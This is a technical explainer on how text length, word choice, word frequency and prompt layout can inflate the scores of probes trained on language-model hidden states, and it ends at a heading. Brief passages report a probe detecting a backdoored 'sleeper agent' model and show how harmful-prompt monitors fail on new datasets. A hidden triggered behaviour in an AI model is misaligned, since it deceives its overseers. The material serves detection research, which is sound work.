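# Controlling for text length and word choice when probing language model representations

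## What a probe measures and how a confound can raise its score

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal states contain. To probe a language model, a researcher collects texts that express some concept, called the target concept, and texts that do not. The researcher records the numbers the model computes while processing each text, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart from those numbers alone. Computational linguists were the first to use probes, for properties such as verb tense. AI safety researchers now train them to detect emotion, falsehood, harmful requests, or signs that a model is under evaluation.

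A high probe score suggests that the model represents the target concept, but texts that differ in the concept usually differ in other ways too. Texts about grief may be longer than the neutral texts, or contain the word "wept", so a classifier can separate the two groups by length or vocabulary alone. A confound is a property other than the target concept that differs between the labelled groups and could produce the probe's score.

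### From texts to a score

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called the token's hidden state or activation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the probing procedure in symbols for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. At one chosen layer, a text of *n* tokens yields *n* hidden states x₁, …, xₙ, each a list of *d* numbers. Training adjusts the probe but not the language model's weights.

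Texts vary in length and a simple classifier needs an input of fixed size, so the researcher pools the *n* vectors into one. Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe takes the mean, h = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, of the vectors from a middle layer. Researchers also commonly keep only the last token's hidden state, because each token's state draws on all the tokens before it.

Logistic regression multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and converts the sum into a probability: p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A difference-of-means direction needs no iterative training. The researcher subtracts the average of h over the neutral texts from its average over the grief texts to get a vector d, then scores any new text by d·h. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of true and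 false statements, found that difference-of-means directions were about as accurate as logistic regression and had a stronger causal link to the model's outputs.

The score should come from texts the probe has not seen in training. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) uses a typical split, with 80% of the statements for training and 20% for testing. Accuracy is the share of the held-out texts that the probe labels correctly. It depends on the cut-off above which the probe labels a text "grief" and on the mix of texts. If nine in ten texts are neutral, a probe that labels every text "neutral" has an accuracy of 90%.

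AUROC avoids both problems. It is the chance that a random positive text scores above a random negative one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden bad behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. A difference-of-means direction computed from a few contrasting prompts, such as a question about doing something dangerous answered yes and answered no, separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99.

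In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, and what one should compare it to. We can't answer without some account of what else could have produced the score.

### The confound in symbols

Write Y for the label (1 for grief, 0 for neutral), H for the pooled hidden states, and S for a surface property of the text, such as whether it contains an emotion word. Suppose two things:

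1. H carries S, meaning that some function of H recovers S better than guessing would.
2. S goes with Y, meaning that P(S = 1 | Y = 1) differs from P(S = 1 | Y = 0).

Then H predicts Y, unless the readout's errors happen to cancel the association. Neither condition involves the target concept, so this holds even if H contains no information about that concept.

Researchers should expect the first condition to hold. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, contextual embeddings (vectors that a model computes for words in their context) contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Processing a sentence cannot add information, and it loses none if different sentences always get different vectors. This does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover the information, because pooling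 can discard some of it and the rest may be encoded in a form that the probe cannot use. Still, for something as crude as a distinctive word, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that H does not carry it. The second condition depends on the dataset, which the researcher can partly control.

A small calculation gives the size of the effect. Let 80% of the grief texts and 10% of the neutral texts contain an emotion word, with equally many texts of each kind. A detector of that word alone, which answers "grief" whenever it finds one, is right on 80% of the grief texts and 90% of the neutral ones:

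accuracy = (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 85%.

A keyword search would match the probe's AUROC of 0.85. Only the grief text has the word in 72% of grief–neutral pairs, and in another 26% the texts tie because both have it or neither does. AUROC counts each tie as half a correct ranking, so the total is 72% + 13% = 85%.

If S occurs in a share *a* of the positive texts and a share *b* of the negative ones, the detector's accuracy is ½ + (a − b)/2. A probe may recover S only imperfectly from the hidden states, but this can leave most of the confound's effect in place. If the probe correctly identifies whether the word is present 95% of the time, with errors spread evenly, the accuracy drops only from 85% to 81.5%. Confounds can also combine to raise the accuracy. Suppose 80% of the grief texts and 10% of the neutral ones are also long, and length is independent of vocabulary within each group. A rule that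 answers "grief" for any text that is long or has an emotion word is right on 96% of the grief texts and 81% of the neutral ones, for an overall accuracy of 88.5%.

The same arithmetic runs through a difference-of-means direction. Suppose, to keep it simple, that expressing grief shifts the hidden states by a vector *c*, that containing an emotion word shifts them by a vector *s*, and that the two shifts add. Then the difference between the group averages is

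d = c + (a − b)s = c + 0.7s.

If the model doesn't represent grief, c is zero and the direction reflects only emotion-word vocabulary. If it does, the direction reflects both grief and that vocabulary.

A probe with a perfect score may still rely partly on a confound, even when the concept is present in the hidden states and would be enough by itself. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. In their setup, the concept has its own separate features in the hidden states, and those features alone give 100% accuracy. The classifier still puts weight on a correlated feature if that feature also separates the examples nearest the boundary, because using both puts the boundary farther from those examples. For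 example, suppose grief texts lie at (1, 1) and neutral texts at (−1, −1), where the first number is the concept and the second the confound. A boundary that uses only the concept is at distance 1 from each group, while a slanted boundary that uses both is at distance 1.41, so the max-margin classifier uses the slanted one. Logistic regression on separable data moves towards the same solution if it trains long enough.

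### Why held-out texts do not expose it

Testing on held-out texts guards against overfitting, in which a classifier memorises its training examples and fails on other texts. It does not guard against an association that the training and test texts share. If the researcher splits one collection at random, emotion words appear in about 80% of the grief texts and 10% of the neutral texts in both the training and test sets, so the word detector scores 85% on both. Collecting ten times as many texts from the same source only makes the 85% estimate more precise.

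Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show how far this can go. They trained probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using seven open-weight models and the last token's hidden state at the last layer. In the main comparison the benign prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, accuracy lay between 98.8% and 100%. The same probes then met prompts from other collections:

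| Test prompts | Kind | Accuracy across models and training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Same datasets, held out | benign and malicious | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly | benign | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench | malicious | 0.0–30.5% |
| AdvBench | malicious | 0.4–43.4% |

The probes classified most of the new malicious prompts as benign. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned to detect phrasing and trigger words rather than harmfulness, and further experiments in the same study support this.

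The collapse in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the probe stopped distinguishing malicious prompts from benign ones, because accuracy depends on the cut-off. A new dataset can lower every score, so that malicious prompts fall below the old cut-off but still rank above benign ones. An AUROC over the new malicious and benign prompts would have shown whether this happened. The results do show that a probe can score 99% on held-out texts and still fail almost completely on another dataset.

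### Three claims that one score may seem to support

Researchers draw conclusions of different strength from a good probe score. The weakest is that a probe can predict the label from the hidden states for texts like those in the test set, which is exactly what a held-out score measures. A stronger conclusion is that the hidden states vary with grief itself and would still do so among texts of equal length and similar vocabulary. The strongest is that the model uses that information and its output would change without it.

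Controlling for confounds helps establish whether a probe can predict a concept because the model represents it. If the probe still scores well when length and vocabulary can't help, those two explanations are ruled out, and it is more likely that the model represents the concept. No control on the texts can show that the model uses the concept, because the probe is a separate classifier that plays no part in the model's computation. Belinkov calls this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of probing.

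Testing for use means intervening on the model: changing the hidden states and watching the output. In amnesic probing, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher takes the probe's weight vector w and removes from each hidden state the part that lies along it,

h′ = h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w,

then checks whether the model does worse at its ordinary task. Results have gone both ways. Among the experiments that Belinkov reviews, a 2018 study adjusted hidden states with the help of a probe for the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, and the model got better at making verbs agree. The 2021 study that introduced amnesic probing found that a high probe score did not have to mean a large loss once the property was gone. More recently, *Detection Without Correction* (2026) trained probes to flag hallucinations, a model's false statements. Steering the hidden states to correct the errors failed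 in all seven models tested. A failed intervention is not proof that the information goes unused, since the model may hold it in more than one place.

Confounds matter at this stage too. If w mixes grief with emotion words, removing it removes some of both, and either loss could cause a drop in performance. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection to amnesic probing. Removing confounds from the probe is therefore useful even to someone who only wants to know whether the model uses the information, though it cannot replace the intervention.

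Some philosophers define "represents" to require use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria from Harding, one of which is that the system uses the information in the activations to perform its task. Under that definition, no probe score could establish that a model represents something, because a probe score can't establish use. The weaker sense above is closer to how probing papers tend to use the word.

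For some purposes, accurate prediction is enough. A monitor that flags dangerous requests works if its flags are accurate on the traffic it receives in deployment, whatever features they are based on. But flags based on a confound stay accurate only while the confound is correlated with danger.

### From sentence embeddings to safety monitors

The earliest probing studies date from 2015 and used word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for single words. Researchers soon began probing sentence embeddings, which compress a whole sentence into one vector, and they worried about confounds almost from the start. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016, conference version 2017), Adi, Kermany and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a word occurred in a sentence, given a vector for each. When the absent words were drawn at random from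 the corpus, the classifiers tended to memorise which words were usually present. The researchers then rebuilt the dataset so that every absent word also occurred as a present word in another example.

A year later, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) made this kind of repair a design rule in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. They built ten probing tasks and required that "nuisance variables such as lexical cues or sentence length should be controlled for". In their verb tense task, for instance, no target verb form appears in both the training and the test sentences. In 2019, researchers introduced control tasks, which give the probe random labels to see what it can learn without the concept. In a survey published in a journal in 2022, Belinkov brought these criticisms into one framework and recommended that researchers report baselines and proper controls. Belinkov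 also noted that hardly anyone had studied how the size and composition of the probing dataset affect the result, although confounds of this kind enter through the dataset.

In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues reviewed 274 studies, published between 2015 and August 2023, that probed language models for linguistic knowledge. About 74% used classifier probes, and only 12.5% dealt mainly with problems of method.

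By then, researchers had begun probing for different concepts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposed probes as a first filter for conversations in which a mistake could badly hurt the user. Such a filter adds little computation because the monitored model already computes the hidden states. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their findings informed misuse probes now running in the public versions of Gemini. They also report that existing kinds of probe, trained on short prompts, did poorly on long ones. New probe designs dealt with the length problem, but probes also needed more varied training data to hold up across other changes in the prompts.

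Concepts like these are harder to isolate than verb tense because nobody can list the words that express them. Researchers often have a language model write the examples. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) used one model and one prompt to generate all the examples for its four concepts, to avoid patterns that would reveal the label. The paper acknowledges that subtler patterns may still reveal it.

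## How text length reaches the probe

Text length raises a probe's score if the labelled groups differ in length and the hidden states encode length. Researchers can count tokens to check whether the groups differ. Hidden states usually encode length, partly because of how researchers pool them and partly because language models track it.

### What length alone can score

Suppose the token counts in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, and with mean μ₁ for the positive texts and μ₀ for the negative ones. The score then depends only on the standardised difference, d = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ, the gap between the means in standard deviations.

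To find the AUROC, draw one text from each group and subtract the lengths. The result also follows a normal distribution, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances of independent quantities add. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For accuracy, with equally many texts in each group, the best cut-off is halfway between the means. Each mean is then d/2 standard deviations from the cut-off, so

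best accuracy = Φ(d/2).

| Mean tokens | Standard deviation | d | AUROC | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 80 | 20 | 1 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 60 and 80 | 10 | 2 | 0.92 | 84% |

The gap in average length is 20 tokens in both rows, so readers can't work out how much length could contribute if a paper reports only averages.

Length can also distinguish two groups whose average lengths are equal. Suppose both groups average 100 tokens, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 30 in the second. Ranking the texts by length gives an AUROC of 0.5. But a rule that assigns every text within 16 tokens of the average to the first group, and the rest to the second, correctly classifies 89% of the first group and 59% of the second, for an overall accuracy of 74%. Researchers should therefore match the whole histogram of lengths, not just the mean.

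In some datasets, text length barely predicts the label. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to separate safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, a collection whose safe prompts sound dangerous. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.508, which corresponds to a d of about 0.03, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, so a difference in length between the two groups can't explain the probes' scores.

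### Mean pooling and the template

Chat models receive each text inside a template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends. If a researcher averages over all tokens, the template goes into the average too. Let the k template tokens have the average hidden state t, and let c now stand for the average over the other n − k tokens. The pooled vector is

h = [k·t + (n − k)·c]/n = c + (k/n)(t − c).

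So h lies a fraction k/n of the way along the line from c to t. With 10 template tokens, that fraction is 0.25 for a 40-token text and 0.125 for an 80-token text. The two pooled vectors differ by 0.125(t − c) even if the content tokens have the same average in both texts and no token encodes its position. If every grief text had 80 tokens and every neutral text had 40, a difference-of-means direction would equal −0.125(t − c). This direction would separate the groups perfectly, although it contains no information about grief.

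Real texts also differ in c, so the shift matters only where it is large compared with that variation. The shift shrinks as texts grow, because template tokens make up a fraction of only 0.025 at 400 tokens and 0.0125 at 800. But even a single template token can cause a large shift if its hidden state has an unusually large norm. If that norm is 100 times that of a typical content vector, going from 40 to 80 tokens moves the average by about 1.25 times the typical norm. Researchers can avoid this shift by leaving template tokens out of the average.

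Mean-pooled vectors can encode length even without a template. Adi and colleagues averaged fixed word vectors, which contain no position information, and trained classifiers to sort Wikipedia sentences into eight length bands. The classifiers were right 45% to 65% of the time, against 20% for always guessing the most common band. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, so vocabulary wasn't the main cause. They had expected no length information in these averages, and they found a likely explanation in the size of the vectors. Word vectors point in different directions and partly cancel, so the average tends to get smaller as more words are included.

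The average of n independent word vectors with mean m and total variance v has an expected squared norm of ‖m‖² + v/n. The v/n term halves when a text grows from 40 to 80 words. A linear probe can barely detect this change directly, because the expected average is m for any n. It can detect text length more easily if the researcher first rescales each average to unit norm, because longer texts then tend to have a larger component along m.

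### The last token comes later in a longer text

The last token's hidden state can still reflect text length, because the model has already done some averaging over the text. In attention, the step that moves information between tokens, each token takes in a weighted average over tokens, with weights that add up to one. In decoder-only models, the usual design for chat models, that average covers only the token itself and those before it. If the last token's weights are all equal, the first token gets 1/40 of the total in a 40-token text and 1/80 in an 80-token text. The amount of the first token left in the last token's hidden state then measures length, by the same arithmetic as in mean pooling.

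Models also need some signal of word order. Some add a separate vector for each position, which puts the position directly into the hidden state. Most open-weight models now use rotary position embeddings, which make the match between two tokens depend only on how far apart they are. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found traces of absolute position in the attention patterns of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, even though a model with rotary embeddings should in theory be able to distinguish position 50 from position 100 only through the surrounding tokens. In Llama the traces were about as strong on random tokens as on ordinary text, so they don't come from the content.

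Ruscio and colleagues identify two sources. One is the effect just described, in which the sum that normalises the attention weights covers more tokens at later positions. The other is the first token, which can attend only to itself. Its hidden state is therefore the same in every text that starts with that token, and attention carries this constant signal to later tokens.

Most of the effect was in the first few positions. It fell about fourfold from the first five tokens to the next seven, then halved over the following thirteen, and was small after that. This leak alone would hardly separate a 60-token text from an 80-token one. But the study measured attention patterns, and a model can build a far more exact token count in its hidden states.

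The strength of the position signal depends on the architecture. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) probed encoders, in which every token draws on the whole text, including later tokens. With a separate vector for each position, a probe recovered a token's position in the early layers with an R² of 0.99, where R² is the share of variation that the probe's predictions account for and 1 is perfect prediction. With rotary embeddings, R² never exceeded 0.32. This fits Ruscio and colleagues' account, because encoders lack the restriction to earlier tokens that produces much of the leak. Probing results from encoders may therefore understate how much information about length a decoder-only model carries.

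### How precisely models track length

Early studies of sentence embeddings found that they carry a lot of information about length. Adi and colleagues' classifiers predicted length with 82% to 87% accuracy from the final state of a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word. Conneau and colleagues used six length bands and got over 99% accuracy from networks trained to reproduce their input sentence, 79% to 90% from networks trained to translate it, and 67% from averages of word vectors. Accuracy on length fell as translation training went on, and they suggested that a network loses this superficial feature as it captures deeper properties of the sentence.

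The hidden states of large language models contain information about text length. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, had Llama, Phi and Qwen models summarise sentences and recorded the hidden states at each step. They then trained a small neural network to predict from these states how many tokens the model had written so far. In their main comparison, R² at the output of the second layer was at least 0.93 for all but one combination of model and prompt. By the last layer it had dropped to between 0.60 and 0.92, so a probe on a late layer has less length information available, though still plenty. The summaries were short, and a neural network can pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss.

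A linear probe also does very well on at least one kind of count. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which is common in source code and old email archives. Predicting the next line break requires a count of the characters since the last one. On prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, a linear probe on the hidden states after layer 1 predicted this count with an R² of 0.985. The model computes the count by adding up token lengths. The count restarts at every line break, so it equals the length of the text only when the text is a single line.

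Gurnee and colleagues also showed that the model uses this count. When they took the part of the hidden states that encodes the count and replaced it with the average for a different count, the model's line breaks changed accordingly. This part occupies about six dimensions, in which the average hidden states for successive counts form a twisting curve. A linear probe can therefore respond to a band of lengths, such as 35 to 55 characters, as well as to whether a text is longer or shorter. In practice, then, a probe could use length to separate two groups with equal averages and unequal spreads, as in the earlier example. Because the curve spans several dimensions, removing a single length direction would leave much of it in place.

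Length can reach the probe even before the model has written anything. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) predicted the length of a response from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and several fine-tuned versions of it. At the last token of the response, the prediction was already accurate around layer 2. At the first token, before the response was written, a usable signal appeared only around layer 10.

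*How Much is Left?* (2026) probed one token earlier, at the end of the prompt. On natural-language datasets, a linear probe predicted the answer's length with 57% to 88% of the error of a constant guess. In one setting, a regression on the prompt's length and word counts achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess without using hidden states, so only part of the signal needs to come from anything like a plan.

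Prompts of equal length can still differ in the expected length of the model's answer, which the probe can detect. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in two sentences and answers harmless ones in ten. A probe at the last prompt token could separate the two kinds of request by expected answer length, without using any representation of harm.

### Distance between words

Length also affects probes that work on pairs of words. A structural probe maps hidden states into a space where the distance between two words should match the number of grammatical links between them. Researchers use it to test whether a model represents a sentence's syntax. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested such probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and the older model BERT, using natural and purpose-built sentences.

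One set of sentences had adverbs between the subject and the verb, as in "The cat quickly and silently walks". At a distance of just three words, the share of subject–verb links that the probe found fell by 0.4. Nearby nouns also caused errors. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as "keys". The predictability of the words made little difference.

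Diego-Simón and colleagues trace part of this to the training data, in which most grammatical links join neighbouring words, so a probe that favours neighbours does well. They add that the models may also encode distant links less faithfully, or in a curved form that no linear probe can capture. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The probes still far outperformed a baseline that used only the distance between words, so proximity accounts for only some of their success.

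In the earlier examples, length raised a probe's score, but it can also lower one. A probe that does worse on a new dataset may have failed to capture the concept, or the new texts may be longer than its training texts. Length was the problem for Kramár and colleagues' misuse probes, which were trained on short prompts and did poorly on long ones.

### Tokens, words and characters

The studies above measure length in different units. Adi et al., Conneau et al. and Zhang et al. count words, Moon et al. count tokens, and Gurnee et al. count characters. Two texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens, because a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, typically gives a common word one token and a rare word several.

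Two groups of texts can have the same average word count but different average token counts. If both average 60 words, but one uses everyday vocabulary at 1.2 tokens per word and the other uses medical terms at 1.6, they average 72 and 96 tokens. With a standard deviation of 20 tokens in each group, Cohen's d is 1.2 and token count alone gives an AUROC of 0.80.

Tokens are the right unit for the effects of pooling and position, because n in the formulas counts tokens. But groups matched on tokens can still differ in words and characters. In the example, a medical text cut to 72 tokens would have only 45 words, and Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest that a model can recover a difference in characters too. It is therefore sensible to compare the groups in tokens, words and characters. If they agree in one unit and differ in another, they also differ in vocabulary, and trimming will not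 fix that. Tokenisers also vary between models, so groups matched for one model may not match for another.

### When length belongs to the concept

For some concepts, length is part of what the researcher wants to detect rather than an accident of the dataset. Detail is one such concept, unlike a topic such as grief, because a two-word answer can hardly be detailed. If a researcher probing for detail matches the two groups on length, the comparison is between dense answers and padded ones, which is a narrower concept than detail. A lower score on the matched texts would therefore not show that the original probe relied on an irrelevant property.

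Whether to adjust for length depends on where the difference in length came from. If answers are longer because they contain more detail, length is a consequence of the concept, and adjusting for it removes some of the concept as well. If the grief texts are longer because they came from essays and the neutral ones from photo captions, the difference would vanish with another source, and the researcher should remove it. For many concepts, both causes may contribute. Distressed people may write more, for example, and a dataset may exaggerate the difference. Separating the two parts requires an assumption about how much longer distressed writing should be, so it is best to report the score with and without the adjustment.

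*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) defends letting answer length affect its scores. Its method uses a likelihood ratio to distinguish answers from different sources, such as an owl-loving model and one with no special prompt. The score is a sum over tokens, so it grows with the length of the answer. The paper argues that this is legitimate because the method uses no information about which source writes longer answers. That defence does not extend to a trained probe, which can learn this from its labels. The paper also removed the effect of answer length by regression. The AUROC for single answers changed by at most 0.01 in every comparison except the one for the owl-loving model, where it fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

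## How word choice, word frequency and prompt layout reach the probe

Texts of equal length can still differ in word choice, word frequency and layout, and a probe can exploit all three. Hidden states preserve much of the exact wording, so the probe can memorise which words go with which label. Hidden states also differ between common and rare words, and a fixed layout, such as a list of answer options, can identify one class.

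### Words stay readable through the layers

A language model starts by looking up a fixed vector for each token, called its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. The mean-pooled vector of a text is therefore

h = Σᵥ fᵥeᵥ + u,

where eᵥ is the embedding of token v, fᵥ is the share of the text's tokens that are v, and u is the average of everything the layers have added. A linear probe with weights w computes

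w·h = Σᵥ fᵥ(w·eᵥ) + w·u.

The first sum is a word-count classifier in which each token has its own weight, w·eᵥ. Training can set these weights freely if the embeddings are linearly independent, which is possible for at most *d* different tokens, where *d* is the number of dimensions. Even a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and a small probing dataset may contain fewer different tokens than that.

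The average of a sentence's word vectors retains information about which words the sentence contains. *Probing with Noise* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) averaged the vectors of each sentence's words, using GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. A small neural network then predicted from this average which of 1,000 target words the sentence contained, with an AUROC of 0.997.

Later layers of a language model could cancel the embeddings. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the wording survives in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to recover every token from its own hidden state. This was easy in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle of the network. Recovery improved in later layers, then got worse near the end, so information about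 the wording does not fade steadily with depth.

Their other test used sets of three sentences. One set has the original "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", a paraphrase that begins "Individuals are positioned close to a table", and a distractor that only changes "open" to "closed" in the original. A layer passes if the original and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. A layer with random distances would pass a third of the time.

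Shared words caused failures at every depth, most often in the middle layers, where single tokens were hardest to recover, and less often in the late layers. Even the embedding models, which are trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, did poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed. So a researcher who probes a middle layer, as Kramár and colleagues did, can't assume that the model has replaced wording with meaning by that layer.

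The test measures distance, which depends on all dimensions at once, but a trained probe can pick out one direction in which "open" and "closed" differ, even if the two sentences are close overall. The failures show that wording strongly affects the hidden states, but a probe may still be able to find the meaning there.

### Memorising words and their labels

In edge probing, a classifier uses a language model's hidden states to label a word or phrase, for instance to decide whether "Google" names an organisation. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 edge-probing datasets covering ten tasks in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*. They counted the test items that also appeared in the training data with only one label, which a lookup table could solve. These made up 98% of test items in one part-of-speech dataset and 87% in a named-entity dataset, but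 only 3% in a dataset about relations between nouns.

They then removed these items from the test sets and compared BERT and RoBERTa with untrained copies that had random weights. An untrained model has learned no grammar, but it still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can memorise the words. On the part-of-speech dataset, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 72% with untrained BERT and by 15% with trained BERT. On the named-entity dataset, the falls were 34% and 9%. On a few datasets, including the one with 3% overlap, accuracy fell no further with the untrained models than with the trained ones.

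The probes on untrained models evidently relied on memorisation much more than those on trained models. Even the 15% fall may not come entirely from memorisation, because the remaining items contain new words or words with several labels, which are harder for any method.

Researchers can stop a probe from simply memorizing which words go with which label by letting each key word appear in only the training set or only the test set, as Conneau and colleagues did for verb tense. Vocabulary is still a confound, because similar words tend to have similar embeddings. A probe that learns to associate "wept" with grief will probably also give "sobbed" a high score, even if "sobbed" wasn't in the training set.

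Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, used invented words to reduce this kind of help. They trained two syntax probes on ordinary English, then replaced many words in the test sentences with invented ones that had the same grammatical form. They called the new sentences Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The grammatical structure stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have done as well on these sentences as on the originals.

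Both probes did worse on all three models, BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The share of grammatical links that one probe found fell by 15.4 percentage points on average, though it still beat every baseline. The other, a structural probe, was scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances. On that score, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignored the words shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 did worse than a baseline that linked each word to its neighbour.

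The original scores had overstated how well the probes isolated syntax, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes had trained on normal sentences, where meaning helps, and might have learned to do without it if they had trained on invented words. The models may also process invented words poorly, because such words rarely appear in their training data.

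More recent work suggests that a structural probe's score also depends on how varied the vocabulary is. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, scored 42 grammatical relations separately. For each one, they measured the diversity of its heads, the words that govern the relation, such as the verb in a verb–object pair. Their measure is

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x,y)p(y),

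where p(x) is how often x is the head and Z(x,y) is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. Two equally common heads with no similarity give a diversity of 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.5, it drops to 0.42 bits.

In a regression that also included the distance between the words, each extra bit of diversity in a relation's heads went with an 8.2-point drop in the share of links the probe found. Vigneaux and colleagues found this negative effect in all five models they tested. They suspect that the models have trouble encoding a relation whose heads are very different. Repeated or similar heads could also be easier for a probe to learn. The regression can't separate these explanations, but in both cases a difference in score between two relations may reflect vocabulary as well as grammar.

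### Word frequency, norms and large dimensions

Two groups of texts can differ in how common their words are even if no single word identifies either group. Medical notes, for example, contain more rare words than casual messages do. Klubička and Kelleher note, citing earlier research, that a vector's norm correlates with the word's frequency in many sets of fixed word vectors. In fastText, a popular set, the most common English words lie closer to the origin than content words do. Average word frequency can therefore affect a pooled vector.

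In language models, word frequency is also reflected in outlier dimensions, the few dimensions whose values are far larger than the rest. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) found that in BERT and RoBERTa these dimensions affect a token's hidden state in proportion to the token's frequency in the training data. The effect was stronger in the earlier layers.

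Newer models have outlier dimensions too, but those in the last layer reflect the frequency of the word the model is about to predict. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight decoder-only models on 50,000 Wikipedia passages and found between 4 and 38 last-layer outliers per model, out of several thousand dimensions.

Pythia-12B had 36 such dimensions. Setting them to zero cut its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3% and made its predictions more varied. With only these 36 dimensions left, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, most often "the". Four other models behaved similarly, and the remaining three differed in various ways.

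This matters for probes that read the last token at the last layer. If the grief texts break off mid-sentence, where "the" is a likely next word, and the neutral texts end with a full stop, the outlier dimensions may differ between the groups for reasons unrelated to grief.

Large dimensions are a particular problem for difference-of-means directions, which give more weight to dimensions with larger differences. Suppose one outlier dimension has a standard deviation of 20 within each group, and the group averages differ there by 6 because one group uses more common words. Suppose also that 1,000 ordinary dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 and differ by 0.1 each because of the target concept. Along the difference-of-means direction, the gap between the groups is proportional to

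6² + 1,000 × 0.1² = 36 + 10 = 46.

Word frequency accounts for 78% of this gap. If the dimensions vary independently, the AUROC is only 0.61, because the outlier dimension also adds most of the noise. Dividing every dimension by its standard deviation before computing the direction reduces frequency's share to under 1% and raises the AUROC to 0.99.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* rescales each dimension in this way before training its probes. It also compares directions between models by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions. Without rescaling, a few large dimensions dominated this cosine, and it ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across splits of the same data in one model family. Rescaling doesn't remove information about frequency, however, so logistic regression can still use that information if it helps predict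 the label.

### Fixed layouts

Suppose a researcher compares benchmark questions with ordinary user messages to find out whether a model represents that it is being evaluated. Benchmark questions often list options marked A to D and end with "Answer:". If every evaluation prompt ends with that word and no ordinary message does, the last token's embedding separates the classes perfectly before the first layer runs.

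A chat template can end both kinds of prompt with the same tokens, but attention can still carry information about the option labels to the last position. Mean pooling includes the labels directly in the average. If 12 of a prompt's 80 tokens belong to the layout, 15% of the average comes from tokens that the other class may never contain. Trimming the two classes to equal length does not remove this difference.

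To separate evaluation from layout, the researcher needs both benchmark questions written as ordinary messages and ordinary requests written with lettered options. Deleting the options from the benchmark questions may leave other giveaways, such as exam-style phrasing.

Phrasing can mark a class, much as lettered options can. If one dataset consists mostly of "How to" questions and the other of varied instructions, the opening words identify the dataset. Wang and colleagues found evidence that probes rely on such patterns. Their probes for malicious prompts did almost perfectly on held-out prompts but failed on other datasets.

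### How the malicious-prompt probes failed

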